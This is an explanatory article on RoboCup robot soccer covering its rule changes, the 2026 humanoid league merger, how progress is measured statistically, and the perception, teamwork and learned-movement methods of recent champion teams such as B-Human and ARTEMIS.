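Many of these changes removed something that helped a robot find the ball or work out its own position. For example, when the goals had different colours, a robot could tell which way it was facing by seeing one of them. From 2013 the two halves of the pitch looked the same, so the robot had to keep track of its own movements.

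Technical challenges let the organisers test a requirement before adding it to the rules. In 2003 the four-legged league, in which every team used Sony's AIBO robot dog, held an obstacle-avoidance challenge. It went well, and in 2004 the league began to penalise robots for pushing others, unless the offender was its team's closest player to the ball. Lima and colleagues reported much less crowding around the ball. The league also removed the centre beacons that year to make robots find their position from the white lines, as one German team had already done in 2003. In the 2004 final, that team's robots never illegally entered their own penalty area, while their opponents' robots did so nine times.

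Some requirements were introduced too early or were enforced too weakly. A 2004 challenge under changing light was so hard that the winner scored only two goals. The four-legged league also required robots to walk to their kick-off positions by themselves, but some teams never programmed this because the penalty was low.

The technical committees write the rules, while the Federation's trustees decide which leagues exist and sometimes press them to move faster. After the 2013 tournament, the trustees told all the leagues that they were making small improvements instead of aiming for the 2050 goal. The Humanoid League responded by raising the KidSize height limit by half, to 90 cm, and more than doubling the area of the pitch. Teams also influence the rules, and *Robotics competitions as benchmarks for AI research* (Anderson, Baltes and Cheng, 2011) warns that a team with an expensive special-purpose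 device will naturally want it to stay legal.

Teams explain their methods at the symposium that accompanies the tournament. In 2004 it received 118 papers and accepted 30 as full papers and 38 as posters. Many teams also release their code. Two newcomers to the four-legged league in 2004 started from another team's software, and one of them reached the quarter-finals.

Teams can share code most easily in simulation. Most teams in the two-dimensional (2D) league build on a common program called agent2d. For the 3D league, MacAlpine and Stone (2016), in *UT Austin Villa RoboCup 3D Simulation Base Code Release*, published much of the 2015 champion's code but withheld its high-level strategy. In the Humanoid League, shared code is less immediately useful because a walking program written for one robot often needs a lot of work before it suits another.

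### The 2026 merger

In July 2025 the trustees announced a much larger change as part of a plan to concentrate on humanoid robots (RoboCup, 2025). They planned to merge the Standard Platform League with the KidSize class, and the whole Humanoid League eventually joined them to form the Humanoid Soccer League. Alessandra Rossi, a trustee, told AIhub that the new league would be free to define its own format and roadmap. It first played in Incheon, South Korea, in the summer of 2026.

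The organisers argued in RoboCup's *Newsletter #1* that a single set of rules would allow approaches to be compared more directly, and that a larger league would make faster progress. Teams may buy their robots, build them or mix the two. The robots must have roughly human proportions and senses, so the rules permit ordinary cameras and microphones but forbid laser rangefinders and 360-degree cameras.

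The league has three divisions, which RoboCup Humanoid Soccer League's *Newsletter #2* sets out as follows.

| Division | Maximum weight | Maximum height | Pitch | Players per team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 15 kg | 110 cm | 6 × 9 m | 4 or 7 |
| Middle | 25 kg | 125 cm | 6 × 9 m to 9 × 14 m | 3 or 5 |
| Large | 80 kg | 190 cm | 9 × 14 m to 14 × 22 m | 3 or 5 |

If either team prefers the smaller number of players, both must use it, but the Middle Division requires five a side from the quarter-finals on. The committees expect to raise the Small Division's limits over the next few years and eventually to keep only two divisions, one for robots that would be able to play with children up to age ten and one for robots that would be able to play with teenagers and adults.

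Merging the leagues also meant relaxing some demands. Robots on a team radio each other about where they are and what they see, and the new rules allow each team 12,000 messages a match. That is ten times the limit in the Standard Platform League's final years, according to *B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the Bremen team that dominated that league. The committee also left the old league's visual referee, which tested whether robots could read a referee's gestures, out of the main rules for 2026 (RoboCup Humanoid Soccer League, *HSL Rules Draft Update*, 2026).

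The merger interrupted RoboCup's record of progress. According to DFKI's *Germany's Human Soccer Team Is Out, Bremen's Robots Are World Champions*, the Middle Division is the closest to a continuation of the Standard Platform League because all its teams currently use the same robot. But that robot is larger and faster than the old one, so the division's results can't be compared directly with those from 2025.

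### What a match score can't show

A score compares two teams on one day. A team that wins 3–0 may have improved, or its opponent may have got worse or been unlucky. If every team improves by the same amount, the scores may not change.

Rule changes make old scores even less useful. Gerndt and colleagues expected the average number of goals in the Humanoid League to rise as teams improved and drop whenever the rules became harder, but they found only a weak connection. Goals fell when the middle size class got a larger pitch in 2011, but rose slightly when KidSize got one in 2014. KidSize scoring hardly changed after both goals became the same colour. Gerndt and colleagues suspected that own goals had offset a drop in proper goals, but nobody had recorded own goals.

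Luck matters a great deal in a single match. In the 2026 Small Division, China Agricultural University's team beat GeoHBots 7–1 in a seeding round, then lost to them 6–5 in the third-place match.

Some arithmetic shows how many matches it takes to average out the luck. Suppose that team A truly wins 60 per cent of its decisive matches against team B, leaving out draws, and that each match is independent of the others. A researcher wants an estimate of that rate that will fall within 10 percentage points of the truth 95 per cent of the time. The number of matches needed is approximately

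n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the true rate, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the number of standard errors that covers 95 per cent of a normal distribution. With p = 0.6 and d = 0.1, the answer is 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.01, or about 92 matches. Someone who doesn't know the true rate in advance should plan for the worst case, a rate of 50 per cent, which requires about 96.

The fixtures in RoboCup Humanoid Soccer League's *Results 2026* (2026) show that teams in Incheon played between four and nine matches each. After eight matches, the margin of error in the example is about plus or minus 34 percentage points. Team A would win four or fewer of the eight about 41 per cent of the time, even though it is the better team. A real tournament is even less informative, because most of the eight matches are against different opponents. Playing 92 matches at eight a year would take more than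 eleven years, and the programmers would have rewritten their software many times by then.

Large differences between teams show up in fewer matches. B-Human won all eight of its matches in Incheon, and a team with a true win rate of 60 per cent would do that less than 2 per cent of the time. A tournament can therefore identify a dominant team, but it is much worse at ranking closely matched ones, and it can't show that this year's champion is better than last year's.

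Organisers can make better use of a few matches by choosing a good format. The new league had no earlier results for seeding and no time for every team to play all the others, so it used a Swiss system, which pairs teams with similar records in each round. In *RoboCup Simulation Leagues*, Budden, Wang and colleagues (2015) compared formats by running large numbers of simulated matches and found that a hybrid format came closest to the teams' true ranking in the time available at a World Cup.

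### Replaying old champions

Simulated players are programs, so researchers can save a champion team and play it against its successors thousands of times, as long as the simulator has not changed. The 2D league's organisers kept their simulator essentially fixed from 2003 to 2007 and again from 2010 to 2015.

In *Progress in RoboCup Revisited*, Gabel, Falkenberg and Godehardt tested the four semi-finalists from each year of the second period, 24 programs in all. Each pair played at least 50 times, for a total of more than 17,000 matches, or about 120 days of simulated soccer.

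Newer teams generally did better. With three points for a win and one for a draw, the 2015 teams took about 80 per cent of the points in their matches against the 2010 teams. Teams from at least two years apart always differed by more than chance could plausibly explain. Two of the year-to-year changes, from 2012 to 2013 and from 2014 to 2015, were not significant.

Progress was also slower than in the first period, which Gabel had studied earlier. From 2003 to 2007, each year's teams took between 58 and 84 per cent of the points against the previous year's teams. From 2010 to 2015, they took between 50 and 66 per cent. Gabel and colleagues thought the programs were already so good in 2010 that they had less room to improve. A few institutions also dominated the later period, with the two best taking 68 per cent of all semi-finalists' points, up from 50 per cent in the first period.

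A program lost 10 to 20 per cent of its strength each year, and after three years it won only about 60 per cent as many points as it had against teams of its own year. The researchers found no sign that much older programs, with their unfamiliar styles, started to do well again. Such a recovery would have suggested that programmers might have tuned their teams to beat the latest champions without making them better at soccer.

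Gabel and colleagues also replayed each final 100 times. The 2010 champion won only 19 replays and lost 67, so it was almost certainly the weaker team. They concluded that the stronger team had won every final from 2011 on, but the evidence for 2012 is weak, since the champion won 40 replays and the runner-up won 36.

In *RoboCup 2D Soccer Simulation League*, Prokopenko, Wang and colleagues (2017) ran a longer contest among the six champions of 2011 to 2016, with about 1,000 games for each pair. The champions finished in exact order of year, newest first. This was partly a matter of luck, because the 2014 and 2015 champions drew 2.5–2.5 on average and finished level on points and rounded goal difference, so the researchers had to separate them with unrounded scores. The near tie agrees with Gabel's finding that the league had hardly advanced between those two years.

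The same researchers checked how well the 2016 tournament had ranked its top eight teams by playing about 4,000 games between each pair. The top two teams kept their places in these games, but Ri-one fell from third to sixth and Oxsy rose from fifth to third.

Even with thousands of games, a ranking depends on how researchers turn scores into points. One method averages the points from every game, which gives two equal teams 1.5 points per game each if they take turns winning but only 1 if they always draw. To avoid this, Prokopenko and colleagues rounded the average score to whole goals and then awarded points once for each pair of teams. However, under their method a team that wins by 1.2 goals to 0.5 on average gets only a draw, because both averages round to 1.

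These studies are the best evidence that any part of RoboCup has improved, but they measure improvement only relative to other programs. Gabel and colleagues counted results and did not analyse tactics, so they could not say whether the newer teams cooperated better or just kicked more accurately. The studies also do not show that robots have become better at walking or seeing.

Under the trustees' plan, 2027 would be the last year for the simulation, small-size and middle-size leagues at the international event. That would remove the contests in which progress is easiest to measure, although they may continue at regional events. The plan may not be settled, since the new leagues will cover both humanoids and simulation, according to RoboCup Small Size League's *Major Updates Regarding the Future of the Small Size League*.

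### Measuring real robots

Nobody can store a physical team in the same way. Motors wear out, teams strip old robots for components, and manufacturers stop making spare parts. Behavior may also vary between two robots of the same model, or when one robot moves to a different floor. Even with perfect copies of every old robot, a study as large as Gabel's would need months of continuous play and people to repair the robots.

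Researchers have looked for more informative things to count than goals. Isekenmeier, Nebel and Weigel studied their own middle-size team in *Evaluation of the Performance of CS Freiburg 1999 and CS Freiburg 2000*. Goals were too rare to be much help. The average scoring rate at RoboCup had doubled from 0.05 goals a minute in 1997 to 0.1 in 2000, but even this increase wasn't statistically significant.

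Isekenmeier and colleagues went through eight hours of video from 18 matches and classified what the robots did with the ball. Freiburg's shots rose from 9.8 a match in 1999 to 14.3 in 2000, a significant increase. Matches had also become slightly longer, so shots per minute of play rose less, from about 0.75 to 1. Much of the increase came from a new kicking device. Other measures were harder to interpret. Opposing robots were stuck together at the ball for 18 per cent of play, up from 10 per cent. The researchers took this as a probable sign of better vision and movement, because fewer balls lay unattended.

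Software progress was also hard to separate from hardware progress in the four-legged league. Its fastest walk went from 27 to 41 cm per second between 2003 and 2004, but Sony had released a much stronger AIBO in between.

Researchers later borrowed chess ratings, although RoboCup's founders had proposed nothing like them. *Measuring progress in multirobot research with rating methods* (2004) adapted the ratings to robot teams and found significant improvement each year. The Standard Platform League used a related system called Glicko, in which a team gains more for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. In the league's *The final Glicko ratings (After RoboCup 2025)*, B-Human has 2528 points from 215 matches, and the next team, RoboEireann, has 1918 from 98. Under the usual chess formula, a gap that large gives the stronger side an expected score of about 97 per cent, counting a draw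 as half a win.

Ratings combine results from many tournaments, which eases the problem of small samples. But they are relative, so if all the teams became twice as good, their ratings would stay the same.

### Scoring one skill at a time

Another approach is to change one condition and keep the others fixed. *Performance Competitions as Research Infrastructure* argued that research gets the most from a contest only if it includes such comparisons, and used annual experiments at RoboCup as its example. In 2001 the simulation league's organisers secretly altered the simulator so that players ran at half speed on one side of the pitch. Human spectators could see that something was wrong, but none of the programs could diagnose it, a weakness that ordinary matches would never have revealed.

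Organisers have also used "drop-in" challenges to test whether players can cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. Each team combines players programmed by different groups. Players from teams that did well in ordinary matches tended to do better in these challenges too, which is some evidence that match results reflect more than practised routines.

The Standard Platform League scored some skills separately. B-Human's *Leaderboard Challenges* describes contests in running, passing, dribbling and shooting. In one, a robot walks across half the pitch as fast as it can, first on an open path and then around obstacles. The result doesn't depend on an opponent, so if the course and the robot stay the same, anyone can compare this year's time with last year's.

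RoCKIn, a European project that ran from 2013 to 2015, applied this idea to household and factory robots. Its contests scored both complete tasks and single functions, such as recognising objects. Comparing the two scores helps locate faults. If a robot scores well on recognising objects but fails a task that depends on it, the fault probably lies in how the robot's parts work together.

A disadvantage of separate tests is that a team can build a robot for just one of them. HuroCup, a humanoid contest that a rival organisation started in 2002, deals with this by adding up one robot's scores over several events. In 2009 there were eight, including a sprint, an obstacle run, penalty kicks and carrying weights over uneven ground. Anderson and colleagues, who helped design it, pointed out that stronger arm motors might help a robot lift weights but would make it top-heavy and harder to balance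 in the other events. They originally planned a soccer contest but decided that soccer on a flat, hard floor was a poor test for humanoids, because many teams quickly found a way of walking that suited the floor.

When the Humanoid Soccer League's committees drew up the new divisions, they also planned to add fitness tests to the competition to measure the league's progress from year to year. A robot that failed a test could still play.

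## What must a team of robots solve to play a match?

In a match, a robot needs all its abilities together. Many times a second, it must find the ball in a camera image, work out where everyone is, choose a useful action and carry it out without falling over. One team, B-Human, won all its matches in 2026. Hasselbring and colleagues explain that its software has well over 100 components, each of which solves a small part of the problem. The team wrote many of them for its previous robot, the NAO, and adapted them to the larger Booster K1.

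### From camera image to map

The robot first has to find the ball and the other players. B-Human uses YOLOX, a neural network that draws a box around each ball and robot in the image, 60 times a second. The team trained it on a public collection of RoboCup images and on hand-labelled pictures from its own robots. The K1's wide-angle camera stretches the ball near the edge of the picture and makes robots there appear to lean, so a box alone doesn't locate them accurately. To correct for this, one component refines the ball's position in several steps, and another estimates where each robot is standing from the camera's angle and an assumed robot height.

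The robot also looks for the white markings on the pitch, using both hand-written image processing and small learned classifiers. Most teams in the new league seem to look only for places where lines meet. B-Human also uses the lines themselves, because a robot that sees only a stretch of touchline can still tell its distance from the line.

The robot uses these markings to estimate its position with a particle filter. The filter keeps a set of guesses, called particles, about where the robot is and which way it is facing. When the robot walks, the filter moves every guess to match. It then compares the camera image with what would be visible from each guess, drops the guesses that fit badly and copies those that fit well.

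A particle filter often needs a great many guesses. B-Human gets by with a few because each one contains a Kalman filter, a method for combining a prediction with a measurement. In its simplest form, for a single quantity, the calculation is

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement, so the more certain of the two gets more weight. Suppose a robot predicts that the ball is 3.0 m away, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, and the camera measures 3.3 m, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. Then K = 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8, and the new estimate is 3.24 m. Its standard deviation is about 0.09 m, lower than that of either source alone. For the robot's own position, B-Human uses a more elaborate version that handles angles and distances together.

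The team believes its robots' position estimates are usually accurate to within about 10 cm. That figure comes from comparing recorded data with match videos, and nobody has checked it systematically with an external tracking system.

The ball is harder to follow because it may be still or rolling, and one image can't show which. The software keeps several hypotheses, some for a stationary ball and some for a rolling one, each with its own Kalman filter, and the robot acts on the most probable one. A model of friction then predicts where a rolling ball will stop. For example, a ball that rolls at 2 m/s and loses 0.5 m/s every second will travel another 2² / (2 × 0.5) = 4 m, so a robot can head for the stopping point instead of chasing the ball.

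Because radio communication often fails at competitions, each robot combines its teammates' messages about their positions and destinations with its own sightings. The robots don't share information about opponents, and each robot's map shows only the opponents it has seen recently.

### Choosing a formation

Before the match, B-Human's programmers write a strategy with several tactics and rules for switching between them. The tactics are named like formations in human soccer, by their numbers of defenders, midfielders and forwards. The robots switch tactics based on how many field players are available and whether the ball has been beyond a certain boundary for long enough.

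The robots choose a tactic by majority vote. Each one evaluates the situation independently and includes its vote in its radio messages. If the vote is tied, the lower-numbered player's choice wins. For kick-offs, the robots use only facts they all already have, such as the score, so they reach the same decision without sending messages.

They then have to decide who takes which position. Each robot works this out for the whole team, based on the locations that the players last sent. For its own location, it also uses the one it last sent instead of its more recent estimate, so that every robot starts from the same numbers. If no messages are lost, they all get the same answer.

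### Who goes where?

A formation is complete only when the last player arrives. B-Human therefore assigns players to positions so that the longest run is as short as possible. If several assignments tie, it minimises the second-longest run, then the third, and so on. Patrick MacAlpine and colleagues developed this rule for simulated soccer.

As an invented example, suppose that three field players are at these distances from three positions:

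| | Defender | Midfielder | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 | 1 m | 2 m | 6 m |
| Player 3 | 2 m | 1 m | 6 m |
| Player 4 | 4 m | 5 m | 8 m |

There are six possible assignments. The last column of the next table gives a ranked cost, which will matter for the faster method.

| Defender, midfielder, forward | Runs, longest first | Total distance | Ranked cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 8, 1, 1 | 10 m | 258 |
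| 3, 2, 4 | 8, 2, 2 | 12 m | 264 |
| 2, 4, 3 | 6, 5, 1 | 12 m | 97 |
| 3, 4, 2 | 6, 5, 2 | 13 m | 100 |
| 4, 2, 3 | 6, 4, 2 | 12 m | 84 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 6, 4, 1 | 11 m | 81 |

The first assignment has the shortest total distance, but everyone would have to wait while player 4 ran 8 m. The rule eliminates both assignments with an 8 m run. The other four all have a longest run of 6 m, so the choice depends on the second-longest run, and the two assignments where it is 4 m rather than 5 m remain. Of these, the last one in the list wins because its shortest run is 1 m instead of 2 m. Player 2 becomes the forward, even though the defender's spot is only a metre away. Compared with the first assignment, the players run one metre more in total, but the longest run is two metres shorter.

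Checking every assignment is easy with three players, but there are n! assignments for n players. B-Human had at most six field players in its old league, which gives 720 assignments. A team in an eleven-a-side match has ten field players, which gives 10! = 3,628,800. Trying them all took about 150 ms on a desktop computer. This was about nine times too slow for a program that runs 60 times a second, which has less than 17 ms to do all its work in each cycle.

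The Hungarian method, which dates from 1955, can find the assignment with the smallest total distance without trying them all. B-Human's rule doesn't minimise that total, so the program first replaces the distances with other numbers. It sorts all the distances from shortest to longest and numbers them from zero, giving equal distances the number of the first. It then replaces each distance with 2 raised to the power of its number.

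In the example, the sorted distances are 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 8 m. A 1 m run costs 2⁰ = 1, a 2 m run costs 2² = 4, and runs of 4, 5, 6 and 8 m cost 16, 32, 64 and 256. An 8 m run costs more than all the shorter ones put together, so several short runs can't make up for a long one. The assignment with the lowest total, 64 + 16 + 1 = 81, is the same one that the rule gave.

With ten field players, the Hungarian method takes roughly 0.02 ms, about 7,000 times faster than trying every assignment.

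### Playing the ball

One robot has to leave its position and go to the ball. To choose it, every robot estimates how long each player would need to get behind the ball and face the opponents' goal. The estimate for a fallen player includes the time to stand up, and the robot already playing the ball gets a bonus so that the team doesn't keep switching. Since the robots' information differs slightly, two of them may go to the ball, or none. B-Human has tuned the system to err toward sending two.

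When a robot goes to the ball, its position in the formation stays reserved for it. Before 2022, a teammate would have filled the gap. Leaving it open keeps the players further apart and gives the robot with the ball a teammate to pass to.

Each of the other robots stays in the part of the pitch that is closer to its own assigned position than to any other, and moves towards the point there with the highest rating. The programmers defined the ratings differently for each role. For a defender, for example, points between the ball and its own goal rate higher, and points in the path of a teammate's shot rate lower.

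To choose between a pass and a shot, the software estimates the chance that a pass will reach each teammate and the chance that the teammate will then score. It multiplies the two and compares the result with the chance of scoring directly. If a pass has a 70 per cent chance of arriving and the receiver has a 50 per cent chance of scoring, the result is 35 per cent, so the robot would pass if its own shot had a 30 per cent chance. The estimates come from hand-written formulas based on how close opponents are to the ball's path and how wide the goal looks from a given position.

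Hasselbring and colleagues note that this architecture resembles those of teams in the 2D simulation and small-size leagues over 20 years ago. They attribute their 2026 results partly to their existing teamwork software and partly to new walking and kicking skills that made the software effective. The robots can now walk at up to 2 m/s, which helps them reach their teammates' passes.

### Learning to move

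Teams used to program most movements by hand. For a kick, they recorded joint positions, called keyframes, and the robot moved through them in order whatever was happening around it. For walking, they wrote a program that adjusted the robot's steps using its balance sensors. Tuning a walking program for a new robot could take years, according to Spraggett's *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* (2023).

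B-Human's K1 robots learned to walk, kick and stand up through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Researchers usually begin in a physics simulator, where thousands of copies of a robot can practise at once and falls do no damage. A neural network, called a policy, receives measurements such as the joint angles and the tilt of the body. It sends each joint a new target angle, typically about 50 times a second. The simulator calculates the resulting movement and a reward, and a training program adjusts the network so that well-rewarded actions become more likely.

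Designing the reward takes skill. For one kicking policy, Xu, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input*, used

r = min(6, v · d)

where v is the ball's velocity in metres per second and d is an arrow of length one pointing from the ball to the goal. A ball moving at 4 m/s straight towards the goal earns 4, but at 60 degrees to that line it earns only 2. The researchers capped the reward at 6 so that the robot would have no reason to kick as hard as possible regardless of everything else. They also rewarded it for keeping the ball in view and penalised it for jerky movements, among other things.

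A policy that works in simulation may fail on a real robot, since no simulator reproduces every motor, floor and delay exactly. In an April 2023 thesis, Spraggett described a robot that learned to kick, walk and jump in simulation but could not do so in reality. Spraggett added that no team in RoboCup's humanoid league had yet successfully used reinforcement learning for movement on a physical robot. Teams had already used it to improve how four-legged robots walked and kicked.

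That same month, Google DeepMind released *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues, 2023), which described a much more successful experiment and appeared in *Science Robotics* in 2024. The researchers trained a robot 51 cm tall to play one against one. They first trained one policy to score against an opponent that fell over almost immediately, and another to get up from the ground. They then trained a single policy that imitated both at first. It played against earlier versions of itself, so its opponents gradually improved.

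The first stage proved necessary. When the researchers left it out and rewarded only goals, the simulated robot learned to roll to the ball and knock it in with a leg. When they added penalties for lying on the ground, it learned to get up and stand still.

To prepare the policy for real robots, the researchers varied the simulation, a technique known as domain randomisation. They changed the friction of the floor, attached extra weights to the robot, delayed its measurements by 10 to 50 milliseconds and pushed it every few seconds. A policy that copes with all these variations is more likely to cope with the differences between the simulation and the real world. Without the variations and pushes, the real robots fell every step or two and never scored.

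The researchers compared the learned skills with the scripted movements available for the same robot:

| Skill on the real robot | Scripted | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 0.20 m/s | 0.57 m/s |
| Turning speed | 0.71 rad/s | 2.85 rad/s |
| Time to get up | 2.52 s | 0.93 s |
| Ball speed, standing kick | 2.07 m/s | 2.02 m/s |
| Ball speed, kick with a run-up | not tested | 2.77 m/s |

Haarnoja and colleagues reported these gains as 181 per cent faster walking, 302 per cent faster turning and 63 per cent less time to get up. They also reported that the learned kick was 34 per cent faster than the scripted one, but only the learned kick had a run-up. From a standing start, the learned kick was slightly slower.

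In another test the robot had ten seconds to get up and score. It succeeded in 35 of 50 attempts in simulation and 29 of 50 in reality. The game was also much easier than a RoboCup match. Fourteen cameras around the pitch tracked the ball and both players, so the robot didn't have to find anything with its own camera.

### Kicking what the robot can barely see

A robot's camera gives late and inaccurate information, especially while the robot is running. One remedy is to train the robot in a simulation where the camera has the same faults. In *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) recorded about an hour of data from a real robot as a person moved a ball around it, while a motion-capture system measured the true positions. From the recordings they worked out how often the camera missed the ball, how large its errors were at different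 distances and how late its data arrived, and then added these faults to the simulation.

Their policy receives the last second of observations as well as the current one. During training it also had to estimate the ball's true position, which the simulator knew. This reduced the error in the last second before a kick from 34 to 19 cm. The reduction matters because the robot was supposed to kick with the arch of its foot, which is only 23 cm long.

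The learned policy was also quicker than a rule-based program of the kind used by the runner-up in RoboCup's humanoid league. That program took about two seconds to kick the ball when the robot faced the goal and about five when the goal was behind it, because the robot had to walk around the ball and line up. The learned policy took about 1.5 seconds in every direction because it made the kick part of its last step. On the real robot, the policy scored in about 80 to 90 per cent of attempts from the front half of the pitch and 60 to 70 per cent from the back half, with ten attempts from each position. A team from Tsinghua University used the policy as one module of its software when it won RoboCup's 2025 adult-size contest.

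Xu and colleagues dealt with the same problem by training two policies, a teacher and a student. The teacher gets the exact positions of the ball and goal. The student imitates the teacher but gets noisy positions, with larger errors when the ball moves quickly across the camera's view. It receives only about ten ball updates a second, and none while the ball is out of sight. After imitation alone, the student scored in only 52 per cent of simulated attempts, because the teacher had never had to act with missing information. After more practice with the noisy measurements, it scored in 79.5 per cent, close to the teacher's 81 per cent. A real robot then scored in ten of 15 attempts, but 15 is too few to tell whether it was worse than the simulated one.

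Both policies still depend on a separate detector to find the ball. *DAVIS* (Jin, Huo and colleagues, September 2026) presents a policy that works without one. It takes an image showing the distance to each point in view and directly controls all 25 joints, including the neck joints, so it also learns where to look. The real robot scored on 26 of 38 shots from easy positions, 28 of 49 from medium ones and 33 of 60 from hard ones.

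The researchers still had to build knowledge of soccer into the training. They made the network predict where the ball and the goal were, and without those predictions it never scored. They also trained separate policies for shooting and dribbling and hand-tuned the rewards for each. A person with a joystick chose the direction of the dribble.

Some recent work starts from human movements. In *Learning Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2026), a robot first imitates recorded kicks and then learns to aim them, but it finds the ball with a camera and a laser scanner, which the Humanoid Soccer League's rules forbid. According to *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* (Syarubany, Jang and colleagues, 2026), the strongest shooting by a full-size humanoid comes from RoboNaldo, which also learns from human kicks. It missed its target by an average of 0.73 m from 3 m away and kicked the ball at up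 to 13.1 m/s.

Syarubany and colleagues object that such systems practise walking only as a way to reach the ball. Their robot first learned to walk in any direction and recover from pushes, then learned seven kicks, some of them sideways or backwards. Combining the kicks in one network made them less accurate. In simulation, a policy trained only for one forward kick landed 77.5 per cent of its shots within a metre of a target 5 m away. The combined network averaged 32.2 per cent over all seven kicks, although part of that gap comes from the harder directions.

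*SkillX* (2026) also puts several soccer skills into one policy, which its developers tested on a real humanoid. The policy switches between skills on command, but something else has to choose the command.

### ARTEMIS

Robots can also win without learning their movements. ARTEMIS, a robot from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), won the adult-size competition in 2024, scoring 45 goals in six matches. *A Hierarchical, Model-Based System for High-Performance Humanoid Soccer* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes its system, in which engineers calculated the movements from a mathematical model of the body.

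The robot ARTEMIS estimates its position from pairs of landmarks, such as a goalpost and a corner. For each pair it sees, it uses geometry to calculate every place on the pitch that would give that view. One pair may fit several places because the pitch is symmetrical and the measurements are inexact. The correct answers cluster together among scattered wrong ones, so the program averages a cluster near the robot's previous position. In a test against a motion-capture system, the average error was 17 cm.

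Another program plans a path around the other robots and favours routes without sharp turns, which are slow for a large humanoid. The robot follows the path using model predictive control, which repeatedly compares possible sequences of the next few movements, penalises those that leave the path or come too close to an obstacle, and chooses the best one.

The kick is part of a normal step. When a foot leaves the ground, the software calculates where it must be to hit the ball and adjusts its path to reach that point halfway through the step, when the leg is moving fastest. In a test from several places on the pitch, 42 of 50 kicks went in. This result can't be compared directly with those for the learned kicks, because the robots, distances and goals differed.

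ARTEMIS still relied on machine learning for vision, using a neural network to find the ball, the other robots and the landmarks. On a set of deliberately difficult images, the network found 90 per cent of the balls but only 37 per cent of the robots. The engineers therefore added a separate check that used the camera's distance measurements. The camera returns no valid distance for anything closer than about 40 cm, so the software treated a large area of missing values as a sign that something was very close.

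The main difference between the two champions is in how they move:

| Task | B-Human, 2026 | ARTEMIS, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the ball and robots | Learned, with hand-written corrections | Learned, with hand-written checks |
| Finding field markings | Partly learned | Learned |
| Estimating positions | Hand-designed | Hand-designed |
| Walking and kicking | Learned | Hand-designed |
| Tactics and passing | Hand-designed | Hand-designed |

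### Which AI problems does soccer pose?

Both champions had to deal with the problems that attracted RoboCup's founders to soccer: real-time perception, uncertainty, teamwork and making the parts work together. A small error in estimating the ball's position can ruin a kick, and a rough step shakes the camera the robot then uses to find the ball. The UCLA team pointed out that many other humanoid robots perform only short or partly scripted tasks.

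Teams can program around some of these difficulties. The Tsinghua policy, for instance, takes in information only about the ball and the goal, so other software has to deal with teammates and opponents. The policy also can't determine when keeping the ball would be better than shooting. B-Human's robots can't yet track a ball in the air, and adding that ability is a high priority for the team for 2027.

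Soccer hardly involves some other problems of AI, such as understanding language and handling varied objects. B-Human's players exchange positions and votes in a fixed format and don't need to understand sentences. The ball is almost the only object a robot has to handle, and it can do most of that with its feet, whereas a household robot may have to pick up objects as different as a wet glass, a sock and a bag of flour.

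The aim of the game is also fixed in advance. A soccer robot has a clear score to improve, and the referee tells it when the match is over. A robot asked to tidy a kitchen must work out for itself what belongs where, what to throw away and when to stop.

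## How close are robots to beating the World Cup champions?

In 2026, no team of robots could have seriously challenged the World Cup champions. The humanoids that played the first eleven-a-side match that July were about as tall as a three-year-old. They moved at a slow jog and could not follow a ball through the air. Seven weeks later, a different humanoid ran 100 metres faster than any person ever has. Robots are therefore much closer to the 2050 goal in some abilities than in others, and nobody has yet combined all the abilities in one robot.

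### The 2025 and 2026 tournaments

In 2025, the last year of the old leagues, B-Human won the Standard Platform League, according to the German science news service idw (2025). HTWK Robots, from Leipzig University of Applied Sciences, won the KidSize class. Tsinghua University's team, Hephaestus, became the first Chinese winner of the adult-size class, as reported in Liu and Wei's *成功卫冕！中国队夺得2026年RoboCup机器人世界杯冠军* (2026).

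A year later, teams using robots from one Beijing company, Booster Robotics, won all three divisions of the new Humanoid Soccer League. The Next Web's *Robots swept RoboCup 2026, and they’re coming for the human World Cup* (2026) reported that 38 of the 59 teams used Booster robots. Liu and Wei counted only five such teams in 2025. A team that buys its robots can skip years of mechanical work, which helps explain why entries in the class for the largest robots rose from four to 22.

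The main finals of these two seasons, as Euronews' *Robots sprint and play football at first world games in Beijing* (2025), RoboCup Humanoid Soccer League and DFKI's *Double victory in Beijing* (2026) give them, were:

| Event | Class | Final |
|---|---|---|
| World Humanoid Robot Games, Beijing, August 2025 | Five a side | Tsinghua 1–0 HTWK Robots and Nao Devils (joint team) |
| RoboCup, Incheon, July 2026 | Small | Invic (Wuhan University) 6–3 Hamburg Bit-Bots |
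| RoboCup, Incheon, July 2026 | Middle | B-Human 6–0 HTWK Robots |
| RoboCup, Incheon, July 2026 | Large | Tsinghua 6–2 China Agricultural University |
| RoboCup Asia-Pacific Beijing Masters, August 2026 | Middle | B-Human 9–0 HTWK Robots |
| World Humanoid Robot Games, Beijing, August 2026 | Middle | B-Human 13–3 HTWK Robots |

According to Tsinghua University (2026), the Large Division final was tied 1–1 at half-time, and Tsinghua then scored five times in a row.

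On 5 July, after the official matches in Incheon, B-Human beat HTWK Robots 4–0 in the first eleven-a-side game between humanoid robots. The RoboCup Federation's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) described it as the first game between two "full-sized humanoid robot teams". Each team had the full eleven players, but the robots themselves were not full-sized. They were Booster K1s, which stand about 95 cm tall and weigh 19.5 kg, according to Electronics For You's *RoboCup Advances Autonomous Robot Football* (2026). They played on the league's largest field, which measures 22 by 14 m.

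The length of the match is unclear. Electronics For You reports 45 minutes, while DFKI, whose researchers took part, says only that the teams played one half. A half in the league's ordinary matches lasts ten minutes, so 45 seems unlikely.

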